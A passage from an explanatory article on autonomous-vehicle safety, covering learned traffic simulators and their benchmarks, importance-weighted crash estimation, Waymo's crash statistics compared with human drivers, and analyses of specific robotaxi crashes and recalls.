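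Ahmadi and colleagues also train on the challenge's score, but they reward each simulation by how much the whole set's score would fall without it. This raised the score on Waymo's validation scenes from 0.7804 to 0.7830. When they instead rewarded the model for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, the score fell to 0.7786. They report 0.7867 on the test scenes, but they assume perfect behaviour at traffic lights for every model they list, so that result doesn't belong in the table above. *AutoWorld* lists the same system at 0.7857.

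### What the score does not test

Cornelisse examines the score in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*. On scenes with no recorded collisions or departures from the road, 32 exact copies of the recording scored 0.82 and random behaviour scored 0.45. Her scenes differ from the leaderboard's, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the top entries have little room to improve. Ahmadi and colleagues also suggest that scores may have levelled off partly because the measure is inadequate.

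The score does not depend on when things happen. A grey car that brakes for two seconds before the crossing point has the same speed histogram as one that brakes for two seconds after it, though only the first leaves room for a turning car. The score also does not measure how bad a collision is. It fell from 0.82 to 0.57 when Cornelisse added a collision to each of the 32 copies, but barely changed when she put a collision at every moment of a single copy.

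The recordings contain errors too. In 5,000 scenes, she found that 4.2% of the recorded paths overlapped another object and 16.3% left the road. These were ordinary drives, so nearly all the collisions must be labelling errors. She then removed every collision and road departure from the recorded paths to represent a human driver who makes neither mistake. That driver scored only 0.72, which would have ranked 35th of 36 on the leaderboard.

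That makes the simulated collision rates hard to interpret. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a collision rate of 4.7% for the version of SMART with the earlier remedy. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, an eight-second drive at 15 metres per second would end in a crash about once in 7 million drives. A simulator that matches the recordings well by this score can therefore overstate the frequency of crashes by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

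The simulation leaves out some of what matters most. Its agents are boxes moving on a map, so the challenge doesn't test whether a car's cameras would detect them. It also excludes everyone who comes into view after the simulation starts, including the pedestrian behind the van.

Testers often want to simulate a particular kind of driver, such as an impatient one, and the score doesn't measure whether a model lets them do this either. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports that most models at the top of the leaderboard offer no such control. The paper's own controllable model scores 0.71. Adding control need not lower the score that much, though. Ahmadi and colleagues trained a version of their simulator to send cars to requested destinations. It missed 9% of them, compared with 17% without this training, and its score fell only from 0.7830 to 0.7819.

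### Learning by crashing

In a simulator, a car can learn by driving off a cliff thousands of times, which LeCun says a person can't do. *Imitation Is Not Enough*, an early example from Yiren Lu and colleagues at Waymo, combined imitation of recorded drivers with rewards for safe driving. Ahmadi and colleagues cite it as reducing collisions in rare scenarios by more than 38%. The policy learned ordinary driving from the human recordings and used simulated failures to learn about situations that the recordings rarely contained.

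*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, published in 2025 by Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple, used no recordings. One network controlled all the road users in a fast simulator called Gigaflow and learned by trial and error while driving 1.6 billion kilometres among copies of itself. At the end of training, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents.

The researchers tested the policy on three benchmarks: CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a Waymo simulator that uses recorded traffic. It beat the best earlier results on all three, although it had never seen a human drive. This is good evidence that the policy hadn't merely learned the quirks of one simulator. But all three benchmarks are also simulations, and the 17.5-year figure comes from traffic made up of copies of the policy, which may share habits that people don't have.

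*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) later measured how far self-play drivers differ from people. Agents trained purely by self-play scored 0.68 for human-likeness on Waymo's challenge, with especially unrealistic speeds and accelerations. A small amount of human data raised this to 0.725, and adding more made little difference. A version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755, but it collided more often and completed fewer of its tasks than the self-play agents. It might still be the better choice for simulating the other cars, since a car being tested needs to encounter drivers who make mistakes.

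### The Waymo World Model

Simulated boxes can test a planner, but testing the whole system also requires simulated sensor data. The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, generates this data. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. After further training, it produces matching camera images and lidar data (distance measurements from a laser scanner).

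Engineers can control it in three ways:

- *Driving actions.* They can change what the car does, for example to see what would have happened if it had gone through a gap instead of waiting.
- *Scene layout.* They can change the road, the traffic signals, or the positions of other road users.
- *Language.* They can describe a different time of day, different weather, or a scene that no Waymo car has ever recorded.

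Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant in the road. Its cars can't have recorded many of either, so training on general video gives its simulator an advantage over one built only from driving data.

At launch, however, Waymo published no benchmark results for the model. The examples show that it can generate a convincing elephant, but not whether the car's perception software detects generated pedestrians as often as real ones, or whether simulated oncoming cars brake as often as real drivers would when the tested car pulls out. Researchers could measure detection by reconstructing recorded scenes and comparing what the software detects in the real and generated versions. Braking is harder to check, because no recording shows how a driver would have responded to something the car didn't do.

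### When the training and the test share a mistake

A learned simulator is a predictive model, so everything that makes traffic hard to predict also makes it hard to simulate. If 5% of real drivers fail to react when a car pulls out but only 1% of simulated drivers do, a policy trained in the simulator learns to accept gaps that are too small, like the planner with the same error in the previous section. Testing the policy in the same simulator hides the mistake, because the simulator produces only one crash for every five that would happen on the road.

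Wang and colleagues describe how recordings can cause this kind of error. If a car brakes for an obstacle that the recording vehicle can't see, the recording shows the braking but not the obstacle. The simulator then learns that cars sometimes stop for no reason. When the simulated traffic runs by itself, cars stop without explanation, make unsafe manoeuvres and break traffic rules. Researchers don't see this problem when they compare the simulator's next movement with the recording.

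The proposed remedy, CRAFT, runs the simulator many times from each recorded starting point. The program knows where everyone is in these runs. Rules label the behaviour as reasonable or not, and a second network learns to tell the two apart. When the simulator later proposes several movements for a car, the program multiplies the probability of each by e^(βR), where R is the second network's rating and β sets how much the rating counts. This reduced collisions by 31.2% and traffic violations by 33.2% without retraining the simulator. But the labelling rules cover much the same faults as the test measures, and fewer collisions and violations don't always make a simulation more realistic, since some real drivers run red lights.

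Testing a policy outside the environment it was trained in helps to expose such mistakes. In *Crisp-Drive*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a driving policy inside a frozen world model and warn that errors building up over long rollouts could harm what the policy learns. They tested it on Bench2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, where it can no longer benefit from the world model's errors. It completed 63% of its tasks, 10 percentage points more than the best other world-model method they tried. comma.ai tested its simulator-trained steering policy on real roads.

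Another approach is to vary the simulated traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) runs five planners against four kinds of surrounding traffic, including rule-based drivers, SMART and agents trained by reinforcement learning. If a planner is safe with one kind and crashes with another, the result depends on how other people are assumed to drive. Some of the agents are told to drive aggressively or cautiously but, according to the paper, don't always do so. Comparing the kinds of traffic also won't reveal a behaviour that is missing from all of them.

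### Looking for crashes on purpose

Even a perfect simulator would waste most of its time if it reproduced ordinary traffic, for the same reason that road data contains so few failures. Developers can instead search for situations in which the car crashes, and produce as many of those as they need. The number of crashes then no longer shows how dangerous the car is, because the developers chose how often each danger occurs. *Importance weighting* corrects for this:

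P(crash) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ crashᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

N is the number of simulated runs, and crashᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. p(xᵢ) is the probability of situation xᵢ in real traffic, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the test.

Suppose the oncoming driver is distracted in one left turn out of 10,000. The tested car crashes in 20% of those turns and never in any others, so its crash rate is 2 in 100,000 turns. If developers simulate 10,000 turns with distracted drivers appearing at the same rate, they have an 82% chance of seeing no crash.

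Now suppose they make the driver distracted in half of the runs. About 5,000 of the 10,000 runs have a distracted driver, and about 1,000 end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

1,000 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.00002

which is the correct 2 in 100,000. Its standard error is about 3%. Ordinary simulation would need around 55 million runs to be equally precise.

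The precision can mislead, because the formula takes p as given. If drivers are really distracted in one turn out of 2,000, the true crash rate is five times as high as the estimate, but the simulation produces the same crashes and the same estimate, with the same apparent precision. The figure of 20% also depends on how the simulated driver behaves while distracted. If the simulator contains no distracted drivers, reweighting its results cannot account for the crashes they cause.

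A badly chosen q can also make the estimated crash rate inaccurate. Suppose a dangerous situation happens once in 10,000 turns but the test includes it only once in a million. Most tests of 10,000 runs would miss it. If one run did include it and ended in a crash, that run would have a weight of 100 and add 1 percentage point to the estimated crash rate, which is 500 times the true rate in this example.

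Liu and Feng, who named the curse of rarity, used this method with colleagues in the 2023 *Nature* paper *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the surrounding cars to make dangerous moves at critical moments, then weighted the results to recover the natural crash rate. They report that this made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster.

### Checking the simulator against the world

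The same researchers also drove a real automated car on test tracks while a computer added simulated traffic around it. The car's steering, brakes and delays were real, but a collision with a simulated car caused no damage.

Physical tests are good at finding errors in how a simulator models the car itself. For example, the car that could just stop within 15 metres of a parked van's edge was assumed to brake at 6 metres per second squared. If a track test shows that it brakes at only 5.5, it needs 15.8 metres to stop and hits the dummy. Engineers can correct the simulator after a few such runs. But neither a dummy following a programmed path on a rail nor a simulated driver on a test track can show how people will react.

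To judge whether simulated crashes can stand in for real ones, developers have to compare the simulator with real traffic. They can do this fairly quickly for common events, such as how large a gap drivers accept, how often they yield, and how hard they brake. Cornelisse recommends that future benchmarks measure this kind of coordination and treat collisions separately from human-likeness. Agreement on these events would make a simulator more credible, but it would not prove that the crashes are right, because a model can reproduce ordinary braking well and still have too few drivers who don't brake at all.

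A direct test would compare a car's crash rate predicted in simulation with its actual rate on the road. None of the simulator studies described here does this, so whether their failure rates predict real ones remains untested. Waymo's challenge compares simulated paths with recorded ones, and the self-play studies compare one simulator with another.

Such a check needs a lot of driving. To estimate a crash rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, researchers need to observe about 96 crashes. At the human rates that Kalra and Paddock used, that takes about 50 million miles for reported crashes, which a large driverless fleet can cover, and about 8.8 billion miles for deaths. The check would also test the simulator only for the software that drove those miles and the cities where it drove them, while developers most want to use the simulator for software that hasn't been on the road yet.

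## What have driverless cars on public roads shown?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. On its safety data page, Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
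|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The figures include crashes that other people caused. They also come from Waymo, which sells the rides, so it matters how the company chose its benchmark for human drivers.

### Which human drivers?

Waymo gets data on its own crashes from reports that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required operators to file since 2021, and data on human drivers' crashes from police records. Waymo's researchers published the method in peer-reviewed papers. The latest, by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash.

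The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little to compare. It uses human crashes from the same counties and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Comparing a fleet's crashes per mile with the first figure would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as equally safe human drivers.

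NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

The choice of area makes a bigger difference. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, uses 1.27, because it covers the wider urban area and doesn't adjust for unreported crashes or for the busy streets where Waymo drives. IIHS also counts Waymo's crashes more narrowly. It finds that Waymo's injury rate is 76% lower than the human rate, while Waymo finds that it is 90% lower.

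### An outside count

For that comparison, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from IIHS, started with 977 incidents that operators had reported between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed those that happened off public roads, weren't crashes, or occurred under manual driving. They then read the written accounts of the remaining 736 and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of them to the police.

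Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Judging the accounts was subjective, but Teoh and colleagues counted every "maybe" against Waymo.

The figures for particular groups are much less certain. The cars had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human one, but the uncertainty interval runs from 62% below to 269% above. With five times the mileage, Waymo now reports nine crashes that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65.

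About half of the Waymo cars in these 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. This helps explain the low injury rate but not the airbag rate, because airbags deploy in an empty car too. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the comparison is between new cars full of sensors and the average human-driven car, which may be old, so it mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. But when the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared injury claims over 25 million miles with those for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo's were still 90% lower.

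Both comparisons are with people as they actually drive, including drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that doing better than the average of these drivers does not by itself make a driverless car safe. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, describes the cars in its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

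### Too few deaths to compare

Waymo's percentages imply that its cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. Because of random variation, a count of three is consistent with a true average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between 85% and 99% if the human figure is right.

In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, Waymo's 271 million miles would include about six fatal crashes. Its driverless cars have been involved in at least two. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In September 2025, according to the newspaper article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and was hit by another car, whose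 driver fled.

Two crashes are compatible with a true average of up to 7.2, which is more than six. Waymo says it doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. This roughly matches Kalra and Paddock's calculation that 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody died.

### Where the difference is largest

Waymo's injury crashes by type allow a rough look at what the cars do better:

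| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Nearly half of the avoided injury crashes are at intersections, where drivers most need to predict what others will do. Crash counts can't show whether this is because driverless cars predict well or because they never run a red light, never look at a phone and wait for larger gaps.

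Rear-end crashes fell least, and they now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In IIHS's smaller sample, Waymo's rate of running into another vehicle was 91% lower than the human rate, while its rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower. The second difference could be due to chance. A car can brake to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, but it can do much less to keep the driver behind from hitting it.

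*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the share of crashes that belongs to each type, which doesn't require mileage data. This method covers every operator that files reports, but it can't show whether any of them crashes less often than people do.

Waymo was the only operator in the IIHS sample that had published enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. It was involved in 488 of the 736 crashes, Cruise in 141, Zoox in 53 and other companies in 54, including test drives with a person at the wheel. Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi company, and Zoox belongs to Amazon. Without enough mileage data, Zoox's 53 crashes could mean safe driving or very little driving.

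### When the prediction was wrong

Official reports on individual crashes contain what the statistics lack, an account of what the software predicted. (A recall of a driverless car usually means a software update for the whole fleet.)

In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It was travelling at about 44 mph, so it was then about 110 metres away and had ample room to stop.

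The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and switched between classifications several times. After each change, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it could not calculate her speed and often treated her as standing still. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 7 metres in five seconds, enough to cross two lanes.

Herzberg was visible to the sensors, and her movement was regular. The uncertainty was about what kind of object she was. The software could have assigned probabilities to several kinds of object while still tracking her as one moving object, since its position measurements did not depend on the label. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so even a correct label might not have led to a correct prediction of her path.

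Besides making wrong forecasts, the software delayed its braking. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but a feature meant to prevent needless emergency stops held back the braking for a second. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of its drivers.

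In 2022, a Cruise car in San Francisco was making an unprotected left turn while an oncoming car sped towards it in a lane for buses and right turns. Cruise's software predicted that the other car would turn right, across the Cruise car's path, so the Cruise car braked in the middle of the junction. The other car went straight on and hit it, and people in both cars needed treatment. Cruise told NHTSA that its software could predict another vehicle's path incorrectly or react too little to a sudden change, and it updated the software in 80 cars.

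The lane was good evidence that the driver would turn, but drivers sometimes go straight on from turning lanes. The uncertainty was aleatoric, at least given what the car could observe, and the car's response suited only one of the two outcomes. A contingency plan, ideally made before the car entered the junction, would have covered both.

**Cruise, 2023.** Another of the company's cars braked too late and ran into the back of an articulated bus at about 10 mph. The car had detected both halves of the bus earlier, but the rear half then blocked its view of the front. Cruise explained that the software predicted the rear half's motion from the expected path of the hidden front half, although the sensors had a clear view of the rear half slowing down.

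Keeping a belief about a hidden object is sensible, as with the pedestrian behind the van, but here the software relied on that belief over a direct observation that contradicted it. The error was epistemic because it came from the software's model of how the two halves move together. Cruise updated the software in 300 cars.

In 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and stuck out at an angle across two lanes. A driverless Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. In its recall report of February 2024, Waymo said that its software had predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly because the two vehicles faced different directions.

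This was epistemic uncertainty too. A vehicle's heading is normally a very good predictor of where it will go, and the software had presumably learned this from many vehicles that moved the way they pointed. Two cars made the same mistake within minutes, which also shows that having several copies of one model helps little.

In 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas approached a car that was coming from the side of the road. The robotaxi slowed and steered to the right because it predicted that the other car would pull out in front of it. The other driver stopped instead, and the robotaxi braked too late to avoid a collision. Zoox recalled 270 vehicles because they could predict another car's movement inaccurately. As in Cruise's left turn, the other driver could have either pulled out or stopped, and the robotaxi's manoeuvre worked only if the driver did what it had predicted.

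### Failures of perception and of priority

Cruise's most damaging crash happened in October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while pulling over to the side of the road. Its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and had not detected that she was under the car. Pulling over was the planned fallback after a crash, but the plan depended on correctly locating the person. Cruise ended its driverless service that month.

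Some failures happen even though the car has detected the obstacle. In May 2024, a Waymo in Phoenix drove into a wooden utility pole at about 8 mph. The software had given the pole a low damage score, so it penalized a path that hit the pole only slightly. Better forecasting would not fix that, because the pole was stationary.

Two of Waymo's recalls in 2026 also concerned the road itself, one over flooded roads and the other over closed work zones on highways. A car may enter such a place because it doesn't recognise the hazard or because it recognises the hazard and drives on, and the two faults need different corrections. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Federal data then listed no Waymo incidents at freeway construction sites in Phoenix, so the company acted there before a reported crash. Waymo's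 published comparison with human drivers covers neither freeways nor snow.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo, she ran into the road from behind a tall parked vehicle, and the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) reports that the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before hitting her and that, according to the company, her injuries were minor. NHTSA and the NTSB were still investigating in June 2026, so the only account of what the software did is Waymo's.

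Waymo said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Simple mechanics makes this plausible. If the car braked at 6 metres per second squared, it started braking about 4.2 metres before the point of impact. A driver who braked equally hard but began a third of a second later would have been going about 14 mph at the point of impact.

The same mechanics raises another question. A car that braked equally hard from the same place would have stopped in time if it had been going slightly slower:

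√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

So driving little more than 1 mph slower might have prevented the collision, ignoring the child's own movement. No forecaster could have known this particular child was there, but children are likely near a school, and how much to slow down for one who may be hidden is a question of priority. If the investigators find fault, it may be with the car's speed rather than its reaction.

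### A model of a careful driver

Judging whether a car reacted late requires knowing when it should have reacted. Waymo (2022) argues against a fixed reaction time, because people respond quickly when the car ahead brakes hard and more slowly when a danger builds gradually. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) notes that danger in real traffic often has no clear starting point. Waymo therefore measures reaction time from when events begin to contradict what the driver expected.

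Waymo's earlier model, NIEON (a "non-impaired" driver with "eyes on the conflict"), estimates when an attentive person would respond. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor, the Reference Driver (ReD), developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD also determines the response, such as braking, swerving or both.

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe how the model works. At each moment, the simulated driver:

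1. estimates another vehicle's distance and speed from how large it looks and how fast it grows, and misses any growth below a threshold
2. imagines many paths the vehicle could take, and favours those that follow the traffic rules until the vehicle starts to break them
3. works out how badly the present plan would turn out across those paths, which is the measure of surprise
4. adds this surprise to a running total, and makes a new plan only when the total reaches a set level

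In one simulation, a simulated driver follows another car at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds behind, and the car ahead suddenly brakes. The driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise to respond, and 0.2 to move a foot to the brake pedal, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds. If surprise had accumulated twice as fast, that step would have taken 0.3 seconds. Engineers can judge a driverless car by putting the simulated driver in the same situation and comparing when each brakes and how severe any collision is.

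Schumann and colleagues set the model's parameters by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of emergency, then tested it on a third without changing them. In one version of an emergency used for tuning, an oncoming car drifts straight towards the driver. Most people in the driving simulator crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. When the researchers allowed it to evaluate ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52%. So some of the model's crashes happened because, like a person, it can evaluate only a few plans in time.

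That makes ReD a realistic model of people but complicates its use as a standard. Waymo calls it a benchmark for a "careful, competent" driver, but a computer can weigh far more options than a person in the same half second, so matching ReD may be too low a standard. The three emergencies in the paper also involve only other vehicles, not a child on foot. If the simulation starts when the child appears, with the car at 17 mph, it tests only ReD's reaction. Waymo says ReD can also model how a competent driver avoids such a conflict. Testing that for Santa Monica would mean starting the simulation earlier and letting ReD choose its speed past the parked vehicle.

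### One incident, every car

A company can correct a driving mistake across its whole fleet, whereas a teenager who brakes too late is the only one who learns from it. After the two collisions with the towed pickup, Waymo changed the software in all 444 of its cars within about a month. A fleet also encounters rare problems sooner than a single driver does. If a fault shows up once in 30 million miles, a fleet that drives 3 million miles a week will encounter it about every ten weeks. One person would need about 35 lifetimes of driving, at the 850,000 miles per lifetime that Waymo assumes.

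Developers can also find faults without a crash. Waymo uses an automated "Critic" to look for bad driving in the millions of miles its cars cover each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. It checks safety, obedience to traffic laws, and how smoothly the car turns and brakes. It can send a near miss to an engineer before the same fault injures someone. But like any second check, it can miss the same problems as the driving software.

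Every car has the same fault until the correction arrives. Human drivers make more mistakes, but they don't all misjudge a towed pickup in the same way. The correction can also fail. In late 2025, the Austin school district reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, and had done so five more times after a software update meant to prevent it. Waymo then issued a recall.

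Driverless fleets therefore still improve partly through real failures, some of which hurt people. They need far fewer failures than trial and error from scratch would, because the cars could already drive well before they carried passengers, and fixing one failure can improve every car. But each fix also changes the software, which makes earlier crash statistics weaker evidence about the newest version. Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions because each version alone would have too few crashes to analyze.
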